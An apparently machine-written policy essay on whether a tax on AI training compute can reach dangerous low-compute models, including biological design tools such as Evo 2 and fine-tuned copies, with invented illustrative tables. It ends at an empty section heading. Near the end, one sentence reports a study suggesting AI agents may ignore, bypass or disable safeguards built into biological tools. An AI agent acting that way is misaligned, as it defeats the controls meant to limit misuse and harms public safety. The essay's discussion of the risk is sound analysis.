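# Training-compute taxes and dangerous AI models that need little compute

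## What a training-compute tax charges and which models it barely reaches

A training-compute tax charges developers for the computation used to train an AI model. Training involves an enormous number of multiplications and additions on specialised chips, and the developer counts these operations and pays a set rate for each one. Governments can't measure a model's danger directly, but they can measure computation, which is a rough guide to it. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and more capable models can do more damage, either because somebody misuses them or because many people rely on them and they fail.

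Economists call this kind of tax a *corrective tax*, or Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou. It makes whoever causes an *externality* pay its expected cost. An externality is a cost that an activity puts on people who are not party to it, such as the harm factory smoke does to neighbours. Under a corrective tax, the factory owner burns another ton of coal only when it is worth the price of the coal plus the cost of the smoke. The *tax base* is the quantity that the tax measures and charges. The choice of base matters because taxpayers cut back on whatever their bill depends on. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that a tax on data centres' electricity use encourages AI companies to use less electricity, while a tax on the grid capacity they reserve encourages them to keep their demand steady.

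Some dangerous models need very little training compute, including biological design models, small language models used in cyberattacks, and modified copies of models that anyone can download. A tax on training compute charges their makers next to nothing. The obvious fix is to set different rates for different domains or kinds of training data, but it is unclear whether that can make the tax reach these models without turning it into regulation by category.

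### Who has proposed taxing compute

No government appears to have enacted a tax on training compute as of late 2026, though the evidence is indirect. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for local, state and federal governments in the United States, and none is a tax on training compute. The closest are taxes on cloud computing, chips, data-centre electricity and tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The list does not cover other countries. Virginia has approved what Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first US tax tied directly to data-centre electricity use, but data centres use electricity for answering customers' questions and for work unrelated to AI as well as for training.

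Economists who have discussed taxing compute have mostly considered it as a source of revenue. Faivre and Cen cite Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who consider compute alongside consumption, capital, tokens and AI services as possible things to tax once income shifts from wages to the owners of capital. That shift could reduce US federal revenue, about three-quarters of which comes from taxes on labour, by Ramzanali's account. Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to price its harms, to move money from those who gain to those who lose, and to pay for regulators. The possible externalities they list range from water prices to catastrophic risk.

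A compute tax meant for safety has to draw on corrective-tax theory and on laws that already use compute as a threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the two best-known laws of this kind, neither of which charges developers per operation. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and requires its provider to evaluate it and report incidents.

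Taxes have some advantages over such rules. Firms already know how to file taxes, governments already know how to audit them, and the US Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority through budget reconciliation. Faivre and Cen add that a tax can put a price on a measurable activity without anyone having to settle contested definitions of AI. This last advantage holds only for a tax with a single rate, because taxing biological models and chatbots at different rates would require someone to settle what counts as a biological model.

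### The formula and three bills

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the amount of compute used to the distance a car has travelled, and the chip's speed to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Running at that speed for a week, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Multiplying that figure by the number of chips and the number of weeks gives the model's training compute.

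The tax is then one line:

tax = rate × FLOP

At a rate of $1 per 10^18 FLOP, chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple, the tax on a training run of 10^26 FLOP would be $100 million, and the tax on a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be $2 million. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, might take 10^21 FLOP and be taxed $1,000. An A100 running at full speed adds about $1.12 in tax per hour. At that speed, the $100 million bill corresponds to about 10,000 A100s running for a year, and the $1,000 bill to one A100 running for a little over five weeks.

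A training-compute tax must also define which operations count. Heim and Koessler note that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, as do Pistillo and colleagues. Most of the arithmetic happens in *pre-training*, the long initial run in which a model learns from a large and varied body of data. Fine-tuning and other *post-training* follow. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that later stages usually add around 1% to the total, and that counting them would mean measuring again each time a downstream developer fine-tunes the model. The EU's AI Act instead adds the stages together.

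Whether the law counts post-training compute makes little difference for a threshold but more for a tax. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. So a developer who has paid $100 million in tax on pre-training could pay another $1 million in tax on post-training and get an improvement that would have required $400 million or more in extra tax through a larger pre-training run. If the law counts only pre-training compute, that improvement is untaxed, as is every fine-tuned copy anyone makes afterwards.

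Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 for three successive versions of its Claude Sonnet model, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Their pre-training results were nearly identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model practises tasks and receives a signal for success. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warned in the same publication that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. A tax on pre-training alone would push them the same way.

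### What a tax on a proxy can achieve

An ideal corrective tax would charge each developer the expected harm of each model. Nobody can measure that harm, so a compute tax charges for training compute instead, on the assumption that the two rise together. In *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020) found that, under certain conditions, the share of the possible welfare gain that a proxy tax captures equals the R² from a regression of the true harm on the tax base.

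R² measures how well a straight line fits a set of points. Here each point is a model, with its compute on the horizontal axis and its expected harm on the vertical axis. If every point is on the best-fitting line, R² is 1, and you can work out a model's expected harm exactly from its compute. If compute doesn't help predict harm at all, R² is 0.

The link to welfare comes from the way that mistakes in a tax add up. Suppose the tax on some kind of model falls short of its harm. Developers will then train some models that are not worth their full cost to society. The bigger the shortfall, the more of these there are, and the worse the worst of them is, so the total loss grows with the *square* of the shortfall. Overcharging does the same damage in reverse by discouraging models that were worth having. The best proxy tax is therefore the one that makes the sum of squared gaps between tax and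 harm as small as possible, which is exactly what a regression line does. In symbols:

R² = 1 − (squared gaps left by the best straight-line tax) ÷ (squared gaps left by charging every model the average harm)

Here are six invented models, taxed at $1 per 10^18 FLOP.

| Invented model | Training compute | Tax owed | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model A | 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | $95 million |
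| General model B | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | $60 million | $65 million |
| General model C | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $30 million | $30 million |
| General model D | 10^25 FLOP | $10 million | $10 million |
| Biological design model | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | $2 million | $80 million |
| Fine-tuned copy without safeguards | 10^21 FLOP | $1,000 | $40 million |

For the four general models, R² is 0.99, so a compute tax does nearly everything a perfect tax could. With the last two rows included, R² falls to 0.35. Even 0.35 overstates what a workable compute tax could do, because the fitted line does not start at zero. It charges every model a flat $37 million plus about 49 cents per 10^18 FLOP. A student who fine-tunes a harmless poetry model would owe $37 million, and no legislature would pass such a tax.

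The plain formula, rate × FLOP, has no flat charge. It reduces the sum of the squared gaps in the table by about 65% compared with no tax, which is an easier baseline to beat than charging everyone the average. More than 99% of the remainder comes from the bottom two rows. Raising the rate would not help much, because it would overcharge the top four rows long before it noticeably affected the fine-tuned copy.

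These calculations depend on strong assumptions. The simple version assumes that an extra dollar of tax discourages about as many models of one kind as of another, and that developers don't respond by redesigning their models to use less compute. Real taxes on proxies can work poorly when such assumptions fail. Sandler and Knittel (2019), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, studied petrol taxes as a way to charge drivers for air pollution. Drivers of dirty old cars and clean new ones pay the same tax per gallon, and drivers differ in how much they cut back when the price rises. The study found that the best available petrol tax would remove less than a third of the welfare loss from the pollution.

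A proxy can still be useful without being precise. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2016), in *Sufficient Statistics for Imperfect Externality-Correcting Policies*, an earlier version of the same work, tried the method on three cases. Random errors in measuring the harm reduced a policy's benefits only slightly, as did failing to vary the policy properly from place to place. But fuel-economy rules that ignored how long different types of car stay on the road captured only a quarter to a third of the gain available to rules that took lifespan into account. The large losses seem to come from leaving out something that varies systematically. Dangerous models that need little compute are a problem of that sort, because the compute figure consistently understates the danger of the whole class.

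### The dispute over compute as a measure of risk

Nobody has computed the R² for real AI models, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because no one has a list of models with their true expected harms. The existing debate is about whether compute is a good enough basis for a legal threshold.

Heim and Koessler make the case for targeting training compute. *Scaling laws* describe regular relationships between the compute used in training and the errors a model makes in prediction. Fewer errors tend to go with greater capability, which tends to go with greater risk, both because a capable model is more useful to an attacker and because more people come to depend on it. Compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. A cloud provider can help to check it without seeing any trade secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so the burden falls on companies with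 money. That burden is hard to dodge, because a developer who uses less compute will, other things being equal, end up with a weaker and therefore safer model. This is a valuable property in a tax base, since most ways of avoiding a tax don't reduce the harm.

Pistillo and colleagues list much the same advantages, but caution that practical abilities can arrive in jumps even though prediction errors fall smoothly as compute rises. The early versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, were very poor at arithmetic, and then performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If dangerous abilities arrive in the same way, harm will rise in steps while the tax rises in a straight line, so the tax will be too high just below each step and too low just above it.

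Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made the opposing case in a July 2024 essay, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarizes it for policymakers. (Cohere sells language models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them.) Capability depends on much besides compute, including cleaner data, better model designs, fine-tuning, and tools such as search. Risk in turn depends on much besides capability, including what was in the training data and where people use the model. The primer also lists small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B over Falcon 180B and Aya 23 8B over BLOOM 176B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

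Those examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train if it is trained on enough text. Faivre and Cen put Llama 3's training data at 15 trillion tokens, against roughly 240 billion for GPT-3, and a tax on FLOP would charge for training on all that text. The examples do show newer models beating older ones, which is a sign of general progress in technique and a problem for any fixed schedule of compute charges.

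Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold. They grant that compute is "an imperfect proxy for risk", and they want to use it only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would be examined more closely, and the findings would determine what their developers must do. Pistillo and colleagues say the same. I think this argument defends thresholds well but gives almost no support to a tax.

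When a filter wrongly catches a harmless model, its developer has to go through an evaluation, after which the regulator can decide to take no further action. A tax has no later stage to correct the mistake, because the compute figure alone determines the bill. Their argument also covers only general-purpose models. They accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and leave those partly to other regulation.

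A tax does have one advantage over a threshold. Cohere's primer warns that developers may game a threshold by stopping just short of it, which they can't do with a tax that rises evenly from zero.

### General capabilities that get cheaper

A model can escape a compute tax if training methods have improved since the government set the rate. Better designs, data and training techniques let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, an improvement usually called *algorithmic efficiency*. The developer then owes less tax on a model that is just as dangerous.

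On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the announcement as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less", and relays a clarification that the figure includes post-training. At the example rate, Anthropic would have owed less than $100 million each for some of the most capable models in the world. The disclosure covers only "most" of the models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought it consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more.

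A few days before the disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated leading models with a higher figure, roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). At that level, the tax would be $1 billion. Sacks may have had other companies' models in mind, but a tenfold range for the quantity that determines the tax somewhat weakens the claim that compute is easy to verify from outside. A tax authority would need access to developers' records or those of their cloud providers.

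IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026, in Chinese) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers, and McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Sacks objected that 10^25 would burden smaller developers and favor better-funded laboratories. McCandlish also said that compute remains an important foundation of AI research, so the disclosure that most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP does not make compute worthless as a tax base. It does mean that a FLOP in 2026 yields much more capability than it used to.

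Estimates of how much algorithms improve each year vary widely. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of the compute budget every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many different AI tests on a single scale and estimates around sixfold a year. A forum essay of December 2025, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimated how quickly later developers cut the compute needed to match a capability that somebody else has already reached, and got sixtyfold a year. One critic replied that this result rested mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. The critic expected that the estimate would be in line with earlier work if those models were left out.

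The objection is fair for the frontier of research. For a tax, though, the speed of catching up matters instead, because it determines how much the next developer will owe for a capability that already exists. The table starts from a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today and keeps the rate at $1 per 10^18 FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Bill now | Bill after one year | Bill after three years |
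|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | $100 million | $40 million | $6.3 million |
| 6-fold | $100 million | $17 million | $460,000 |
| 60-fold | $100 million | $1.7 million | $460 |

The bottom row is probably too extreme. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with made-up numbers, a technique that makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. If that pattern is common, the gains shrink as the runs needed for a capability get smaller. The compute needed for a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today could still fall a lot, but in that case hobbyists would not be able to train one soon.

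Cheaper chips, unlike better algorithms, do not lower a tax charged per operation, so as chip prices fall, the tax makes up a larger share of what the developer spends. CNAS, a Washington think tank, once forecast that the cost of training to a given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, but that forecast combined better algorithms with better hardware.

A government could raise the rate each year to keep pace with efficiency. This is sound in principle, since 10^26 FLOP can train a more dangerous model each year, but officials would have to choose an estimate of how fast efficiency improves. A rate that starts at $1 per 10^18 FLOP would reach about $16 after three years on the lowest of the three estimates, $216 on the middle one and $216,000 on the highest. Heim and Koessler discuss *effective compute*, which adjusts raw operations for better algorithms, and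 conclude that it is a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. They also see reasons to relax a threshold over time, for example if society gets better at defending itself against what a given model can do.

### Models that were always small

The tax on narrow models is low for a different reason, which is that they have less to learn. A general-purpose model needs an immense amount of compute to learn law, cookery, several dozen programming languages and everything else people write about. A model of protein sequences only has to learn about proteins, so it would have needed little compute even if algorithms had never improved. The tax on the biological design model in the invented table is $2 million, against an expected harm of $80 million. Adjusting the general rate for efficiency would leave that model just as undercharged relative to the others in the table.

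Modified copies also need little compute because someone else has already done the pre-training. The 10^21 FLOP of fine-tuning in the example builds on a pre-training run that may have used 100,000 times as much compute. The original developer paid the tax on that run, so whoever strips out the safeguards pays only $1,000.

A higher tax rate for the protein model's domain could in principle deal with that model. Multiplying the rate by 40 would raise its tax to $80 million, equal to its supposed harm. The higher rate would not reach a general model that has come to need little compute, because that model belongs to no special domain. For the fine-tuned copy, matching the tax to the harm would take a multiplier of 40,000, which would have to apply to that run and not to the thousands of harmless fine-tuning runs that use the same amount of compute. To tell them apart, the tax office would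 need to know what the data was for.

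## Biological design models such as Evo 2

The invented biological model in the earlier table took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train and owed $2 million in tax. Those numbers are close to those for Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released in February 2025. Arc developed it with the chip-maker Nvidia and researchers from several universities. Evo 2 is a *biological AI model*, meaning one trained mainly on biological data such as DNA or protein sequences. It is also a *biological design tool*, because it can propose new molecules, proteins or genomes as well as analyse existing ones.

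### What a genome model learns and produces

DNA is a chain of four types of chemical units called nucleotides, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. A genome language model treats the chain as text. In training, the model predicts the next letter of a real genome from the letters before it, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct letter more probable. The genes aren't labeled, but the model predicts better when it learns the patterns they follow. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a progress report from March 2026, lists some of the features that Evo 2 has learned this way, including the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of a gene and the sites where proteins attach to DNA to switch genes on or off.

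A trained model can assign a probability to any stretch of DNA by multiplying its predictions together:

P(sequence) = P(1st letter) × P(2nd letter, given the 1st) × P(3rd letter, given the first two) × …

Geneticists use these probabilities to judge whether a mutation is likely to be harmful. Suppose the model gives the usual letter at some position a probability of 0.8 and a mutant letter 0.01. If the predictions for later letters stay the same, the mutation makes the sequence 80 times less probable, which suggests that organisms carrying it have tended not to survive. Some mutations in the gene BRCA1 cause breast cancer. Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at telling benign BRCA1 mutations from potentially harmful ones, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025).

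The model writes new DNA by picking a letter according to its probabilities, adding it to the sequence and repeating. The result is a text file, so a laboratory then has to make the molecule and test whether it does anything.

Protein language models do much the same with the twenty amino acids that make up most proteins. The company EvolutionaryScale trained one such model, ESM3, to predict hidden amino acids in known proteins from the rest of the protein. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* describes a test in which ESM3 designed a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative, and the protein glowed when researchers made it.

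### What Evo 2 would owe

The larger of Evo 2's two versions has 40 billion parameters. Arc trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes, including those of bacteria, plants, humans and viruses that infect bacteria. The developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants as a precaution, but later fine-tuning can partly undo this.

A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute from these figures is to count about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For Evo 2, each nucleotide is one token.

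6 × 40 billion parameters × 9.3 trillion tokens ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This fits with Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, which puts Evo 2's training compute at about twice ESM3's and 150 times that of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biohub's *ESM3*, which announced the model, puts ESM3's compute at a little over 10^24 FLOP.

An estimate from hardware would be much higher. The larger Evo 2 model trained on 2,048 H100 chips, according to NVIDIA's *Understanding the Language of Life's Biomolecules Across Evolution at a New Scale*, and Arc says training took several months. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so three months at full speed would come to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about seven times the first estimate. This overstates the compute used, because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, and the months may also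 have included test runs. A tax office that had only a cloud provider's record of chip-hours could therefore tax a developer on several times the compute it used.

The table uses the example rate of $1 per 10^18 FLOP. The AlphaFold figure comes from Asimov Press's ratio, and the ceiling for Claude comes from IT之家's reporting. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as having the largest known training run.

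| Model | Type | Training compute | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Protein structure | about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP | $15,000 |
| ESM3 | Protein language | about 10^24 FLOP | $1 million |
| Evo 2 | Genome language | about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | $2.2 million |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | General language | under 10^26 FLOP | under $100 million |
| Grok 4 | General language | about 5 × 10^26 FLOP | $500 million |

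The tax on Evo 2 would be about a 45th of the tax on a Claude model at the ceiling, and less than a 200th of the tax on Grok 4. This gap will probably not close by itself. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It puts recent growth at 3.7-fold a year for leading protein language models, with a wide range of 2.0 to 6.0, and at 2.2-fold for specialised models such as AlphaFold.

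Arc had access to the chips through a partnership with Nvidia. When a chip-maker supplies computation to a nonprofit partner, the law has to specify which of them owes the tax. If the nonprofit does, it may owe cash on computation it never bought at the market price.

Evo 2 is an *open-weight model*, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Arc also released the training data and code. By March 2026, Arc had counted over 88,000 downloads from GitHub and over 100,000 from Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models, but the tax on Evo 2's training compute would have been the same without them.

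Running Evo 2 can still be expensive. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) reports that even the smaller version needs at least eight H100s to process a sequence of a million letters. A server with eight H100s cost $250,000 to $350,000 in 2025, more than most academic laboratories could afford. Shorter sequences need far less hardware, and *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can reduce the requirements further. Arc's progress report describes a distilled version for studying how DNA folds inside the cell, which cut the time and memory needed by a factor of 500.

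### What the designs have done in the laboratory

In 2025, Arc researchers used Evo models to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They fine-tuned the models on the genomes of related phages and tested 285 of the resulting designs. Sixteen of them, about 6%, reproduced and inhibited the growth of the intended bacteria without affecting unrelated strains. Arc calls them the first AI-designed organisms to work in an experiment. Doctors might one day use custom phages to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

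The experiment partly answered a criticism from earlier that year. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* pointed out that nobody had made any of Evo 2's generated genomes and tested them in living cells. It also argued that many tests of the model resembled tests of memory, since the output could be close to something in the training data. The phages show that some designs work, but they don't fully answer the memory criticism, because the phage that served as a template has only 11 genes and the model had trained on thousands of its relatives.

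Models trained with far less compute have also produced working designs. Arc reports that the first Evo model produced functional CRISPR systems, which biologists use to edit genes. That model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion nucleotides, so the same rule of thumb gives about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, which would be taxed $13,000.

An older case, from chemistry, used less compute. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company whose software proposes small molecules that might make good medicines. The software normally avoids toxic molecules, but for a conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers set it to favour them. In less than six hours on an in-house server, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic,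 including the nerve agent VX and many new molecules.

If training that software had taken one A100 chip a full week at top speed, the tax would have been about $190. However, the company made none of the molecules, and the toxicity scores were the software's predictions. Anyone using such a list would still need the ingredients, which governments control for nerve agents, and the skill to work with them.

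### How many such models there are

Evo 2 is far larger than most biological models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* has the broadest count of these models and covers those released since September 2024. Epoch found about 34,000 candidate papers in three databases and used language models to pick out those that described a relevant model. The final list has 1,196 models. Researchers checked 72 notable ones by hand, and AI extracted the details of the others.

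Epoch could find or estimate training compute for only a small subset of the models, with values from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. At the example rate, the tax would range from ten cents to $1 million. Universities produced the vast majority of the models, so most of the taxpayers would be academic research groups. About one in five models is a fine-tuned version of an existing model, most often the protein model ESM-2.

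Only 3.2% of the models have any documented safeguards, and over half of those are frontier language models, which Epoch included for comparison. Without the language models, the share is 1.4%. These figures are weak evidence of how many of the models are dangerous, because most of the models do things like predict whether a drug will bind to a protein, and it is not obvious what a safeguard on such a model would be for. Epoch also has little insight into the models that drug companies keep private.

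*Biological AI models* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, draws on a smaller collection of 480 models and looks at their capabilities, the infrastructure they need and how ready they are for real use.

The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by Toby Webster and colleagues at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading tools by their potential for misuse. It put 13 in the highest band, 8 of which were fully open. These ratings are judgements about capability, since nobody has observed the harm. If they are roughly right, a surcharge on all biological models would fall mostly on tools outside the highest band, which include more than three-quarters of even the leading tools.

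### Whether compute predicts danger among biological models

A higher rate for biology would multiply the tax on every biological model by the same factor. With the multiplier of 40 from the earlier example, the tax would be $89 million on Evo 2, $600,000 on AlphaFold and $4 on the smallest model on Epoch's list. The model trained with the most compute would still be taxed the most, so the surcharge would fall most heavily on the more dangerous biological models only if those also took more compute to train.

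Some evidence suggests that compute matters for these models. Developers of leading protein models have been increasing their compute two- to fourfold a year, which they would be unlikely to pay for if it brought no benefit. Evo 2 was also better at designing phages than the first Evo model, which used less than a hundredth of the compute. But Arc attributes that improvement mainly to a better model design, so it is weak evidence that compute matters.

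Most of the evidence, however, suggests that scale has a limited effect on the capabilities of biological models. Epoch concludes that progress in biological AI seems to depend more on data availability and quality than on raw compute, and that compute might matter even less for capabilities related to misuse. A forum post, *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, describes the effects of scale in these models as modest or inconsistent. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian* reports that the company's later protein models, which have at most 6 billion parameters, match or exceed far larger earlier ones. This is a developer's account of its own product, and it compares parameters rather than compute.

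ESM3's figures also suggest that its developers had more compute than new protein data to use it on. EvolutionaryScale reports 98 billion parameters and 771 billion unique tokens. One pass through that data would take about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule of thumb, so a run of 10^24 FLOP implies that the model went through the data a little more than twice.

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, April 2026) estimates that AlphaFold 2 cost around $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on current hardware. The model learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work to produce. A compute tax would add to the much smaller cost of training, while the data would remain free for anyone to use.

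Training data can also make a smaller model more dangerous than a larger one. When Evo 2 came out, Asimov Press said it had used by far the most compute of any biological model. Yet Righetti and colleagues report that other public models are better at some tasks relevant to misuse, even after Evo 2 is fine-tuned on the viruses that Arc left out of its training data. Two models trained with the same amount of compute could pose very different risks if one trained on plant genomes and the other on human viruses.

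John Halstead, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, largely expected this in 2024. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argued that these tools differ from one another much more than language models do, so compute should be a less reliable guide to their risk. Halstead called it an open question how good a guide compute is, and it remains open because nobody has plotted danger against compute for even a few dozen biological models. The existing evidence suggests that the points would be widely scattered, so the R² in a regression like the earlier one would probably be low within this class, and multiplying the rate by 40 would not raise it.

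### The case that these tools add little risk

Sceptics doubt that biological models do enough harm to justify a special tax. Halstead, who takes the risk seriously, concedes that most of the tools pose limited risks and that thousands of people can already create viruses from scratch without AI. The relevant harm for a tax is the harm a tool adds to what these people could do anyway. As of 2024, Halstead thought novices were unlikely to use the tools successfully, since they require knowledge of both biology and programming. The people who gain the most from them are therefore experts, very few of whom want to hurt anyone.

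Laboratory work is a further obstacle. Arc's team had leading specialists, a well-studied virus and no need to work in secret, and 94% of the designs it tested still failed. In another Arc experiment, 24 designs were meant to switch DNA on in one type of human cell but not another, and 4 of them produced more than a twofold difference. Growing, storing and spreading a pathogen also takes practical skills that a genetic sequence does not provide. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed.

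Evo 2 itself seems poorly suited to use as a weapon. Arc's testers found that its output for proteins from viruses that cause human disease was "effectively random". Righetti and colleagues consider the risk from the model low even after fine-tuning.

Evo 2 has large benefits, and nearly all of them go to people other than its developer, Arc, because Arc gives the model away. Researchers have used it to study how variants of one gene contribute to the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and to sort harmful from harmless mutations in farm animals. Halstead credits biological tools more generally with contributions to vaccines and cancer therapy. Economists call benefits to outsiders positive externalities, and the theory behind corrective taxes recommends subsidising them. A tax that counted only the possible harm would discourage work that there is already too little incentive to fund.

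The strength of these arguments depends on very small probabilities. In the invented table, the biological model's expected harm is $80 million, which could come from a 1-in-100,000 chance that the model enables a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen, costing $8 trillion. A sceptic who puts the chance at 1 in 10 million gets an expected harm of $800,000, less than half the tax on Evo 2 at the ordinary rate. By that estimate, even the ordinary rate is too high for biological models. No experiment can distinguish between chances of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, so a legislature that set a multiplier would have to rely on expert judgement.

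A tool that helps only experts could still be dangerous if one of them worked for a hostile state. Writers on biosecurity have long distinguished between *raising the floor*, which means helping novices do what experts can already do, and *raising the ceiling*, which means helping experts do something new and worse. Worries about language models have mainly concerned the floor, while worries about biological tools have mainly concerned the ceiling. A 6% success rate is also little protection against a group that can test a few hundred designs, though a human pathogen would be far harder to design and test than a phage with 11 genes.

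I think the laboratory obstacle is the sceptics' best argument, because it applies to experts as well as novices and better software does not remove it. The claim that novices can't use the tools is less plausible now than when it was first made.

### AI agents that operate biological tools

Halstead noted in 2024 that general-purpose AI might eventually run biological tools for people who could not run them themselves, but judged it too immature to do so for novices. By 2026, coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs to complete tasks, had become much more capable. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* reports that products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have made computational biology more accessible. A researcher describes the goal in ordinary language, and the agent operates the tools and fixes the errors.

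*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers, explains how AI agents could add to the risk from biological tools. Many of these tools require users to choose the right program, prepare its inputs, type commands and interpret technical output. An agent can help with each step, which lets more people use the tools even if the agent contributes no new biology. It can also help an expert combine several tools and work through many more designs. The paper cites a June 2026 RAND assessment in which agents could already carry out initial tasks in choosing and operating biological tools.

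Righetti and colleagues add that agents can modify biological models and help build new ones. Building them was already getting easier. Three graduate students at MIT built Boltz-1, an open model that matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, in four months. If data is the real bottleneck, as Righetti and colleagues think it may well be, faster programming will not produce many dangerous new models. They also think the bottleneck could differ from one problem in biology to the next, in ways that are hard to predict.

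Agents do much less to lower the barrier of laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum expects that automated laboratories that take orders online could lower that barrier too, but it presents this as a near-future development.

Controls on the agents themselves can block harmless research, as scientists told NTI the safeguards on general models often do. Controls inside the biological tools may be easier to get around. Another RAND study, published in July 2026 and cited by the Frontier Model Forum, suggests that agents may ignore, bypass or disable them.

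A compute tax is difficult to apply here because the danger now comes from two models working together. Suppose an agent trained with 10^26 FLOP operates a protein model trained with 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and their developers paid $100 million and $15,000 in tax, respectively. Connecting the two requires no training, so no more tax is due, even if the connection lets ten times as many people use the protein model. The protein model may also be several years older than the agent. Its developer would then have paid the tax, at whatever rate applied to biology at the time, before anyone knew how many people would be able to use the model.

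A higher tax rate for biological models would not apply to the agent, which was trained mostly on ordinary text and code. The law could extend the higher rate to any model able to operate biological tools, but that would soon include every capable general-purpose model, so all frontier developers would pay the higher rate.

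## Small language models used for cyberattack and fraud

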